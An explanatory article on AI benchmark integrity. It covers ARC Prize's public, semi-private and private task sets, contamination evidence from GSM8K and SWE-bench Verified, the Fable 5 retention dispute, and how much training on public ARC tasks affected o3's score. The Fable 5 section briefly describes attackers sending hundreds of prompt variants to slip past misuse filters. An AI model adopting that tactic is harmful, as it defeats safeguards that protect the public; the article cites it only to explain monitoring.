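# Greg Kamradt on held-out test sets, overfitting and contamination in AI benchmarks

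## Why does Kamradt think a benchmark needs hidden tasks?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare different systems. Most benchmarks are public, which makes them easy to use and check. It also makes large language models hard to test, because companies train them on enormous amounts of internet text that may include the benchmark's problems and answers. The usual remedy is a held-out test set, or holdout set, which consists of tasks that the benchmark's makers keep from developers and use only for scoring.

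Greg Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded it in 2024. According to AI Engineer's *Greg Kamradt*, Kamradt earlier worked in predictive analytics at Salesforce, taught developers through online tutorials, and created Needle In A Haystack, a test of whether a language model can retrieve a fact placed somewhere in a very long input. Kamradt co-led the foundation's first prize competition and announced the new role as president in a January post for ARC Prize (2025).

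### The puzzles and the definition behind them

A task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI is a puzzle on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. The test-taker then gets a new input and must build its output cell by cell. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a technical report that Kamradt co-signed, describes ARC-AGI-1 tasks as having grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten possible values for each cell, typically three demonstration pairs, and two attempts at each test input.

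Kamradt illustrated the design in a June 2025 interview, MLOps Community's *Greg Kamradt* (2025). In one task, the demonstrations show a square as the input and the same square with a border around it as the output. The test shows another square, and the right answer is to draw the border. No other task uses that rule. A different task might require the test-taker to fill in the corners of every shape. Each task requires a new "mini skill", as Kamradt calls it, which the test-taker has to learn from the demonstrations and apply immediately.

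The format follows from Chollet's (2019) definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test departs from that practice. The paper attacked the habit of measuring AI by its skill at a single game. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A program's skill at chess isn't evidence of that ability, because its developers can raise its performance with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

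Kamradt first defines intelligence as a yes-or-no matter of whether a system can learn new things. This is cruder than Chollet's definition, but it is enough for the question of hidden tasks. Kamradt then adds efficiency, measured in energy and training data. He illustrates it with Go, which a person can learn to play at a basic level in perhaps six hours, while the system that beat human players needed a vast amount of training data.

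### Overfitting and contamination in numbers

A training set is the material a system learns from. Contamination means that this material includes test tasks or tasks very similar to them. Overfitting means doing well on particular test material, or on material much like it, without the general ability that the score is meant to show. A model can have either problem without much of the other.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 public tasks, and a system has memorised the answers to 60 of them and can solve a quarter of the tasks it hasn't memorised. It scores 70% on the public tasks, getting the 60 it remembers and 10 of the other 40. On hidden tasks of the same difficulty, it scores 25%.

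More generally, let *m* be the share of public tasks that the system has memorised and *g* the share of unseen tasks that it can solve. Then

public score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*, and hidden score = *g*.

An outsider who sees only the public score does not know *m*, so they cannot tell the system in the example from one that has memorised nothing and can solve 70% of new tasks. Both score 70% on the public set, but they are 45 points apart on the hidden tasks.

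### The argument

In the MLOps Community interview, Kamradt described public data that anyone may train on, alongside a "hidden holdout set". The host, Demetrios Brinkmann, called this "the only way to do it", and Kamradt agreed, repeating the phrase. He offered to explain why, but the conversation moved on to o3-preview, an unreleased OpenAI model that the foundation had tested the previous December. What follows is a rough summary of the reasons he gave at various points in the rest of the interview.

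ARC-AGI tests whether a system can learn something new. If a system has already seen a task and its answer, it can answer correctly from memory, so the tester cannot tell whether it learned anything during the test. Only unseen tasks count as evidence of learning, because the system cannot have memorized their answers. These tasks have to stay hidden because anything public may end up in training data.

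Kamradt's argument depends heavily on its first premise. Chollet grants that skill at a specific task is a good measure when the user wants nothing else from the system. Someone who needs a program to sort one known set of files has no reason to care whether it would work on others. But most people who read benchmark scores treat the tasks as a sample of something larger, such as arithmetic or programming, so Kamradt's reasoning applies well beyond ARC.

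ARC also requires that no transformation come up twice, so hiding a task is supposed to hide its transformation as well. If the hidden tasks reused the public transformations with different grids, a system could learn them all in training and then only have to recognise which one to apply.

Kamradt also argues that the tasks should be hidden from the system's developers. AI systems have already beaten single games, so he would find it more interesting if one beat 50. But if those 50 games are public, developers can study them and build their own understanding into the program, which Kamradt calls "developer intelligence". Success then reflects, to an unknown degree, how well the developers understood the games. To beat 50 games that neither it nor its developers have seen, a system has to work out the rules for itself. Kamradt planned to use this kind of test in ARC-AGI-3, the game-based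 version that the foundation launched in March 2026.

The idea goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper, which distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. "System-centric" generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, while "developer-aware" generalisation requires that they also be new to its developer. For example, an engineer might look through a batch of images and write fixed rules for sorting them. Every image is new to the program, but its rules encode what the engineer noticed.

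Chollet's historical example is ANALOGY, a program Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, Evans had solved the abstract form of the puzzles himself and coded the solution, so the test measured Evans's ability. Intelligence tests depend on test-takers not having practised for them, which testers cannot easily ensure with machines.

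A company could in principle keep a public benchmark out of its training data by filtering carefully, but its engineers could still have read the tasks. This makes the case for hiding tasks stronger than contamination alone would.

### Evidence from arithmetic and programming

The cleanest older measurement of how much difference exposure makes in practice comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and kept them private.

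A comparison like this depends on how closely the two sets match, so they worked to make them similar. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. So if a model did worse on the new set, a difference in difficulty was unlikely to be the reason.

Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models had learned to do arithmetic despite any exposure than that their makers had kept the data clean.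 They pointed out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and that Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, with a drop of 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

These results are for 2024 models, on problems that were already easy for the best of them. They support Kamradt's main point, since nobody could have told from the GSM8K scores which models were overfit, and it took unseen problems to find out. They also suggest that a contaminated score can be too high and still reflect real ability, and that the 45-point gap in the invented example is far from typical.

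SWE-bench Verified is a more recent and worse case. In each of its 500 problems, which come from public code repositories, a model has to fix a reported bug. The model does not see the tests that check its fix, but the original bug report and the human fix are both on the internet, so the tasks were never held out in Kamradt's sense. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

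OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem over up to 15 turns. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the problem. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID. In another case, GPT-5.2 passed a test that required a parameter the problem statement never mentioned. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI compared this to showing students the questions and answers before an exam, and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks in training.

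OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks but did not go quite as far as "the only way". In the meantime, it recommended SWE-bench Pro and reported results on its public part, where it had found contamination to be rarer and milder. That is a defensible stopgap for a company that needs some number to report, but SWE-bench Verified was in the same position when it was new.

### Practice and inspection

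Hiding the tasks keeps a model from memorizing their answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar tasks. Chollet wanted a benchmark nobody could practise for, and chose ARC tasks partly because they seemed hard to generate artificially. By 2024 competitors were generating them in bulk. Chollet and colleagues describe a collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks and a program that produces endless new instances of the 400 public training tasks. The team that scored highest on the private set that year, with 55.5%, had trained its model on public evaluation tasks and synthetic ones, then trained it further during the test on the demonstrations of each hidden task.

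It is debatable whether this is overfitting. In the formula above, hidden tasks remove *m* from the score, but they don't show how a system acquired its *g*. A system that has practised on hundreds of thousands of grids may have become good at grids and little else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on competing definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet's definition supports this objection because it counts practice against a system, and a percentage score alone does not show how much practice the system had.

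However, competitors' systems scored poorly in 2024 when they relied on practice alone. Chollet and colleagues knew of no system that predicted the output grid directly and scored above 11% without adapting to each task during the test. This suggests that the hidden tasks required some learning during the test, at least from systems of that kind.

A drawback of keeping tasks secret is that outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs. Because the problems were public, anyone with enough engineers could have done the same audit.

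The public depends on ARC's organisers to look for faults in the hidden tasks and to admit them. They have done so at least once, when Chollet and colleagues reported that entries using brute-force search had together solved 49% of the private set as early as 2020, so a large part of it carried little information about general intelligence. The foundation also has an outside academic panel, but under ARC Prize's testing policy the panel reviews the methods, not every result.

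Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise with their arithmetic problems. They kept the set private but promised to publish all of it by June 2025, or sooner if three open models of different origins reached 95%. Outsiders could then look for errors, at a point when the problems would be of little further use as a test.

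## How does ARC Prize keep its tasks hidden, and how could they leak?

ARC Prize divides its tasks into three sets according to who may see them. It publishes the public set with the answers. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private set, but it sends those tasks to AI companies' servers when it tests their models, so they might leak.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks in version 2 of the benchmark. Version 1 has 100 of each.

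| Set | Tasks in version 1 | Tasks in version 2 | Who sees them | What the scores are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 400 carried over from version 1 | Everyone | Practice |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone | Self-testing, and comparison with semi-private scores |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize and, during tests, AI companies' servers | The Verified Leaderboard, and the live competition ranking in 2025 |
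| Private | 100 | 120 | A few trusted parties | The final competition ranking |

The Verified Leaderboard is ARC Prize's ranking of systems that it has tested itself. It is where the scores of well-known commercial models appear.

### Why commercial models get a less secure test

The prize competition runs on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Competitors submit their code, which runs there without an internet connection, so it cannot send the hidden tasks to anyone. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not hand over their leading models, so to test them ARC Prize has to send each task to the company's own servers. The company then has a copy of the task, at least briefly.

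For this reason, the foundation kept closed models out of the prize competition in 2024. It announced a separate ranking for them in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* and created the semi-private set to check the scores.

The split limits the damage from a leak. If a company trained on semi-private tasks, the final competition ranking would still be based on tasks that no company had received. But ARC Prize can't use those more secure tasks to test the models that attract the most attention.

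### The rules for testing

ARC Prize's main safeguard is zero data retention, an agreement that a company will not store the prompts sent to its model or the answers returned. The *Official Testing Policy* requires this of every company whose model ARC Prize tests. ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply and works with the companies to prevent accidental storage.

These agreements are promises about computers that ARC Prize doesn't control, and it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time anyway. As a second defence, it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. By the time an old set has passed through many companies' servers, attention should have moved to a newer, less exposed set.

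A model with access to a search engine could also leak part of a task to the open web by including it in a query, so ARC Prize leaves web search off during tests. By default, it gives models no other tools either, such as code execution.

The foundation chooses which models to test, partly to limit how often it sends out the hidden tasks. It caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000 and reports a single run instead of an average. It also tells companies not to use the test as a development tool. A company that could test 20 versions of a model and keep the best would be fitting its model to the hidden tasks without reading them.

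A commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company of this size is under enough "commercial generalization pressure" to resist overfitting. The idea seems to be that paying customers want a model that is good at many things, so a company that spent its effort on coloured grids would lose business. This is plausible, but commercial pressure also gives companies a reason to overfit. Chollet and colleagues mention the common criticism that companies train for benchmarks because high scores are good marketing, and a large company has more customers to impress as well as more to lose.

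Smaller developers can post results on a Community Leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify these results. It may run exceptional open-source entries on semi-private tasks, after checking the code for anything that records sensitive information or contacts unknown services.

Some of the companies that ARC Prize tests also fund it. In 2025 ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs for work on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation accepts money and computing credits and discloses its donors. It promises that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no say in what it tests or when it publishes. It publishes the result for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, and a sponsor cannot ask for longer. Staff and board members with a stake in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab.

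These rules deal with the obvious ways to buy a better score. But ARC Prize still depends on the same companies for access to their models, and would even without the donations.

If ARC Prize believes that someone has targeted its evaluation sets or manipulated a result, it investigates. Its board then makes a recommendation with advice from the academic panel. The foundation can remove the score, announce the removal, and bar the offender, permanently if necessary. But it has to notice the offence first, which may be difficult because a high score from training on leaked tasks can look like the result of real ability.

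### Comparing public and semi-private scores

ARC Prize checks for overfitting and contamination mainly by comparing a system's scores on public and semi-private tasks. When the foundation tried out the semi-private set in 2024, most systems did worse on it than on the public evaluation tasks. Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14%, GPT-4o from 9% to 5%, and Gemini 1.5 from 8% to 4.5%. Icecuber, the program that had won the 2020 competition, fell the most, from 39% to 17%. Only a method by Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, scored about the same on both, with 42% on public tasks and 43% on semi-private ones. His method had GPT-4o write and refine many small programs for each task.

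ARC Prize concluded that the public evaluation tasks seemed to be easier than the private ones, although it had meant them to be equally hard. It offered four possible reasons:

- The sets were small, so chance might have played a part.
- The models might have seen the public tasks in training.
- Developers might have overfitted their solutions to the public examples.
- The foundation had made the public evaluation set first and never matched the difficulty of the others to it.

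Luck is unlikely to explain icecuber's 22-point drop. If the program ran on all 400 public and all 100 semi-private tasks, luck would typically account for a difference of four or five points. Contamination doesn't fit either, because icecuber searches through combinations of hand-written grid operations and was not trained on internet text. The remaining explanations are that the public tasks are easier, or that icecuber's author had them in view while choosing the operations. Luck could explain the smaller drop for any one of the three language models, though all three scores fell. Greenblatt's result is slight evidence against a general difference in difficulty, but luck could have hidden a gap of several points there too.

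ARC Prize now treats version 1's public tasks as easier than its semi-private ones. It says it matched the two sets much more closely in version 2, while in version 3 the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Because of these differences, the rule for community entries that the foundation chooses to verify varies by version. The foundation accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other for version 1, 3 for version 2 and 15 for version 3.

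The limit for version 2 is very tight. Suppose a system has an even chance of solving any task, in either set, and each set has 120 tasks. Its two scores will still differ by luck. The standard error of the difference, which measures the typical size of such a chance gap, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.065, or about 6.5 points.

This system would fall outside the 3-point limit nearly two times in three, even with nothing wrong with it. The calculation probably overstates the problem, because real tasks vary in difficulty. A system that solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones would score almost the same on two well-matched sets. But the match would have to be extremely close, since three points are only three or four tasks.

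Models were scoring 3% or 4% on version 2 when Kamradt gave his MLOps Community interview. He regarded scores that low as noise on a set of 120 tasks, and did not expect to see much of substance until they reached 10% or 15%.

A large gap between a system's scores on the two sets suggests that its developers overfitted to the public tasks, which is useful to know about an open-source entry. But a small gap does not show that a system is uncontaminated, because a system that had trained on both sets would do well on both.

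ARC Prize knows this, so it also tracks how the gap changes over time. By this measure, a narrowing gap is a bad sign, because it may mean that the semi-private tasks are becoming as familiar to models as the public ones.

But the gap also narrows when models get better, even if nothing has leaked. Suppose a system always fails semi-private tasks at twice the rate of public ones because the semi-private ones are harder. When it scores 70% on the public set, it scores 40% on the semi-private set, a gap of 30 points. When it reaches 99% on the public set, it scores 98% on the semi-private set, a gap of one point.

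This is now usual on version 1. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the newest leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5%. Even a perfect public score would be only 1.5 points higher, so ARC Prize can't learn much about a leak from the gap. On version 2 the highest score is 95.8%, which leaves room for a slightly larger gap.

In version 3, a leak would instead widen the gap between the two scores, because models should already do better on the semi-private games and a leak would raise that higher score.

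### Learning about hidden tasks from running times

Competitors on Kaggle never see the hidden tasks, but Kamradt said that some had found a way to learn about them. Their code checked each task for a certain property and waited 50 seconds if it found it, so they could tell from the program's running time whether the property was there. Normally, competitors get back only their score. Kaggle tries to obscure the running times, Kamradt said, but "people get creative" when there is money to win.

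Each trick of this kind reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question. One answer reveals little, but a competition offers many chances to ask. Chollet and colleagues count 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025. Repeated submissions can also make ordinary scores misleading. If a team submits many versions of its program and keeps the one that scores best, that version will suit those particular tasks partly by luck.

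In 2024, Kaggle scored entries on the private set throughout the competition. For 2025, ARC Prize switched the live ranking to the semi-private set and scored entries on the private set only once, after the competition closed. In the interview, Kamradt said the live ranking used public data, but the competition's page lists the semi-private set.

Teams also had to publish their solutions before they could see their private scores. Kamradt said one strong team had refused to publish the year before. He suspected that it wanted either to save its method for a bigger prize the next year or to protect a startup's secrets. ARC Prize took the team off the leaderboard.

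Competitors can't probe the private set because their entries are scored on it only once, at the end. They can probe the semi-private set instead, which ARC Prize also uses to test commercial models. The winners then publish their code, along with whatever they learned about those tasks. Revealing a few facts about the tasks' properties leaks much less than sending a company the whole set.

### The dispute over Fable 5

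In June 2026 the zero data retention rule conflicted with a safety measure at Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. Customers with zero data retention agreements could use Fable 5 only if they gave up those agreements for that model.

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, and the company considered models at this level capable enough to need closer monitoring for misuse. Some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each version looks harmless, and a system that deletes prompts immediately can't detect the pattern.

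By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm, and each access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic's later announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, said that the company had not introduced retention to train on business customers' data and had never trained on that data without permission.

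ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. This concern didn't apply to the public tasks, which anyone can already read.

For ARC-AGI, a refusal leaves the public with only the developer's own scores, which a held-out test is meant to check. ARC Prize itself had warned in its announcement of verified testing that readers can't compare such scores directly, because the tasks and prompts behind them vary. Other organisations did test Fable 5 on other benchmarks, although some also held back their proprietary questions.

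One round of testing would probably have carried little risk. Anthropic had stated a purpose for the data and a date for deleting it, and even zero data retention would have required ARC Prize to trust the company. But 30 days of storage leaves more time for a mistake to expose the data, or for a curious employee to look at it, than no storage does. An exception for Anthropic would also have made it hard to refuse the next company that asked for one, perhaps with weaker controls.

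ARC Prize objected to the terms, not to the company. It published semi-private scores for another Anthropic model in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated July 24.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12 and restored it on July 1 with the 30-day rule still in force (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*). In September the company announced a system that would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero data retention.

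ARC Prize's results page now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on version 1 and 89.2% on version 2, with no score for version 3. It doesn't include the test dates or the retention terms. Anthropic's September offer may have settled the matter, but neither organisation has linked that offer to the scores there. The tests can hardly have taken place before July, since Anthropic had already withdrawn the model when DeepLearning.AI reported the refusal. So nobody had a verified ARC-AGI score for Fable 5 for at least the first three weeks after its release.

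## Did training on public ARC tasks inflate o3's score?

In December 2024, o3-preview scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than any earlier model. OpenAI had trained it on some of the benchmark's public tasks, and critics asked how much of the score came from that training. It probably helped somewhat, but nobody has published a score for the same model without it, so outsiders can't say how much.

### The December 2024 test

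Kamradt described the test in the MLOps Community interview. Early that month, an OpenAI board member emailed ARC Prize to say that the company had a new model with a very good score on ARC. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model was overfit to the public tasks, so it asked the foundation to test it on the hidden ones. Kamradt asked what score the company was claiming, since a different result would have been a big story, and was told 87%. By his account, the best publicly available models were then scoring in the twenties, and systems built especially for ARC were scoring in the forties and fifties.

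ARC Prize spent two weeks testing o3, and Kamradt ran part of the test from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The foundation tested the model on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks, at two levels of test-time compute that OpenAI chose. The model produced 6 samples per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, interpreted each sample as a separate run of the same prompt, with the most common answer counting as the model's answer.

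Chollet published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Task set | Tasks | Score with 6 samples per task | Score with 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 100 | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 82.8% | 91.5% |

At the prices ARC Prize later used for its estimates, the semi-private test cost $26 a task at the lower compute level and $4,560 at the higher. Only the cheaper run met the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard. Kamradt called the test a capabilities demonstration, meant to show what the model could do if OpenAI pushed it to the maximum.

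When ARC Prize presented the results to OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, invited the foundation to join a livestream that Friday. Kamradt said ARC Prize's one requirement was that OpenAI not write the foundation's script. He and Knoop wrote it themselves, and OpenAI approved it.

On the December 20 livestream, Kamradt announced the two semi-private scores and said that ARC is meant to test more than whether a model can "repeat what it's already memorized". In a machine transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, he does not mention that OpenAI had trained the model on ARC tasks. An OpenAI speaker then called ARC a benchmark "we've been targeting". The transcript of a later remark is garbled, but it was apparently that OpenAI had done no specific work on ARC. The programmer Simon Willison took notes throughout the broadcast, and his *Live blog* (2024) doesn't mention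 ARC training data either.

Chollet's written report was online within about an hour of the broadcast, and its first sentence disclosed the training. But many people saw only the video. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, complained that an average listener might have thought the model took the test without preparation, with a few examples, as a person would. He blamed OpenAI and thought Altman's remark about targeting had added to the confusion. But ARC Prize is also partly responsible, since it had insisted on writing its own part.

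### What "tuned" meant

Chollet's report described the tested model as "tuned". In a note, he explained that OpenAI had told the foundation it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, about 300 of 400 tasks. OpenAI had shared no further details.

The public training set is separate from the 400 public evaluation tasks in the table. Its tasks are easier and serve as an introduction. So if OpenAI's statement is accurate, none of the four scores, public or semi-private, came from tasks the company had knowingly trained on. In that case, the training was not contamination in the strict sense, unless some of the 300 tasks closely resembled the test tasks, which ARC's rule against repeating a transformation is supposed to prevent. The more serious worry is overfitting to ARC puzzles in general.

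Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported OpenAI as stating that o3-preview's training included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". This is most likely shorthand for the public training set, because the December wording is more specific and dates from the time of the test, and OpenAI employees also spoke of the public training set. Taken literally, the later phrase would mean 600 of the 800 public tasks, at least 200 of them from the public evaluation set. The public scores of 82.8% and 91.5% would then be partly scores on memorised material.

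Those employees objected to the word "tuned" because it suggested that OpenAI had made a special version of o3 for ARC. One of them wrote that the company used the same general model for all its o3 tests. According to this employee, part of the public training set made up a tiny fraction of the model's training data, and OpenAI did no further fine-tuning for ARC on the final version.

This answers the charge that OpenAI built a specialist. It is weaker evidence of how much the model practised, because a small amount of data can have a large effect if a company uses it intensively. A model might read each puzzle and its answer once, among a huge number of other documents, or it might attempt each puzzle thousands of times in reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer. In either case, 300 tasks could be described as a tiny fraction of the training data, and OpenAI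 did not tell ARC Prize which method it had used.

### Was the practice fair?

Chollet replied to the critics that the public training set exists to be trained on. He added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks to raise the score. Kamradt similarly describes the public data as material "you can go train on". Chollet and colleagues later wrote that the public training tasks are meant to expose test-takers to all the basic concepts they need for ARC, such as objects and simple counting. Even Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules.

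But a score obtained within the rules can still be hard to interpret. Mitchell had valued ARC partly because, as she read Chollet's original paper, a solver should need little or no training on ARC itself. By that standard, 300 worked examples are a lot. The leading entries in the 2024 competition had departed further from it by training on large collections of modified ARC tasks, and they had disappointed her too. She asked whether o3 could do as well without the training. Marcus quotes a related point from Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf accepted that training on a training set is normal, but had hoped that a system close to general intelligence would no longer need to train for a particular task.

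One reply is that people also need to be introduced to an unfamiliar kind of test. When the foundation later tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, it first taught them what ARC was. A language model also has to learn how to write a grid in the required format, and a few training examples would presumably help. This reply would be stronger if OpenAI had used only five or ten tasks. A person can learn the format from a couple of examples, and a model could be given it in the test instructions.

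Critics also objected to the comparison with other models. A chart in the livestream showed o3's scores beside those of OpenAI's earlier o1 models, which ranged from 8% to 32%. They assumed that the earlier models had not had the same preparation. If the critics were right, the chart reflected both a better model and more practice, but a viewer would naturally credit the whole improvement to the better model. Marcus also complained that OpenAI's chart and Chollet's left out results from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which were about halfway between o1's and o3's and would have made the jump look smaller.

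o3-preview compares better with the competition entries, since their developers had trained on the same public tasks and usually on many more. The best of them scored 55.5% on the private set that year, so practice on ARC tasks had clearly not been enough to get one system to 75%. These entries had much tighter limits on computing, though, and Chollet reported that a large combination of them could reach 81% on the private set. Methods made for ARC could therefore solve most of the hidden tasks between them, although no single entry came close.

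Overall, the critics have the stronger argument about what livestream viewers could conclude, though Chollet's is stronger on the rules. Neither argument establishes how much training on the public tasks affected o3's score.

### The gap between the public and semi-private scores

OpenAI had asked whether its model was overfit, which ARC Prize usually checks by comparing the public and semi-private scores. The semi-private score was 7.1 points lower than the public score with 6 samples and 4.0 points lower with 1,024.

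Some of this may be luck, because the semi-private set has only 100 tasks. If we treat the tasks as random draws from two large pools, the standard error of the first gap is

√(0.828 × 0.172 / 400 + 0.757 × 0.243 / 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The same calculation for the second gap gives about 3.6 points. A model equally good at both pools would show a gap at least as large as the first about one time in eight, and at least as large as the second about one time in four. Combining the two results doesn't make the evidence stronger, because they come from the same model on the same tasks.

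Chance could also have hidden a larger difference. The standard 95% confidence interval for the first gap runs from about −2 to 16 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a large one. ARC Prize already knew the public tasks were easier, which would produce a gap even in a model with no overfitting.

More fundamentally, this gap may not show the effect of training on the 300 tasks. OpenAI said it trained on the public training set, but the gap compares scores on the public evaluation set and the semi-private set. If practice on the training tasks made the model better at ARC puzzles in general, it would have raised both scores and might have left the gap unchanged. The comparison can detect memorisation of the public evaluation tasks, but not practice on similar puzzles.

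The semi-private score rules out one simple explanation, that o3 had merely memorised the answers to public tasks, unless the semi-private tasks had leaked earlier. There is no public evidence of such a leak.

### The April 2025 retest

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version directly on ARC tasks. ARC Prize tested the model that month. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 1.9% and 2.9% at the same settings.

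The fall from 87.5% to 53% may have had causes other than the removal of the ARC tasks from training. ARC Prize listed several other changes that OpenAI had confirmed. The released o3 was a different model, could process images as well as text, had less test-time compute available, and had gone through further training for chat and other products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, it was also smaller. In an MLOps Community interview recorded the week after the release, Kamradt briefly explained the lower scores by saying that it was not the same model and used less compute.

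o3-preview's 75.7% and the released model's 41% both came from a setting called "low", but "low" meant 6 samples per task for o3-preview and means briefer reasoning for the released model. The two scores therefore don't show how the models compare at the same level of effort.

The retest was also incomplete. At the medium setting, o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At the high setting, it returned only 37 answers, and 82% of those were correct. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first, so 82% was probably much higher than a full run would have given.

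The April scores were about 35 points lower than the December scores at both pairs of settings. If none of the other changes raised the score, the ARC training added at most that much, and possibly much less. Cutting the compute alone could have lowered the score a good deal, since o3-preview lost almost 12 points when it went from 1,024 samples to 6.

The retest suggests that at least part of the improvement in OpenAI's models did not depend on training on the 300 tasks. The released o3 scored 53% without direct ARC training, while the best o1 model had scored 32%. ARC Prize cautioned that the released o3 had probably been exposed to ARC indirectly, because the public tasks were widely available online.

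o3's ARC-AGI-2 scores are weak evidence either way. They were close to zero, but so were other models' scores at the time, and ARC Prize had designed the new tasks to be harder.

### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of the training, OpenAI could train two copies of the same model in the same way, but leave the ARC tasks out of one copy's training data. ARC Prize could then run both copies on the same hidden tasks with the same number of samples. The difference between the scores would estimate how much training on the ARC tasks raised the score.

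Chollet acknowledged in the December report that the foundation had not yet tested a version without ARC training and so did not know how much of the performance was due to ARC data. Marcus says that Chollet publicly agreed with another scientist, Adan Becerra, that a result from such a version would have been the best thing to present. The April retest didn't provide that result, because it used a different model.

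Testing on the 100 semi-private tasks would have cost about $2,700 at the lower level of compute. Making the second copy would have been the expensive part, and only OpenAI could have done it. Even then, a test on 100 tasks would have detected only a fairly large effect. Mitchell had argued more generally in December that 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions.

The most similar experiment since then used a much smaller model. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, started with the model behind NVARC, the winning entry in the 2025 competition. It has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They trained it further on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, including every public task from versions 1 and 2, and then tested it on the semi-private set of version 2. Every run was limited to four graphics processors and twelve hours.

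The extra training raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. Scores from repeated runs of identical versions of this model had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the gain was modest but probably real. When Nguyen and Trinh also changed how the program used the four processors, the average rose to 33.06%. They also generated almost 96,000 artificial tasks from 12,000 different rules, but no version of the model trained on these did better than the one trained only on the extra real tasks.

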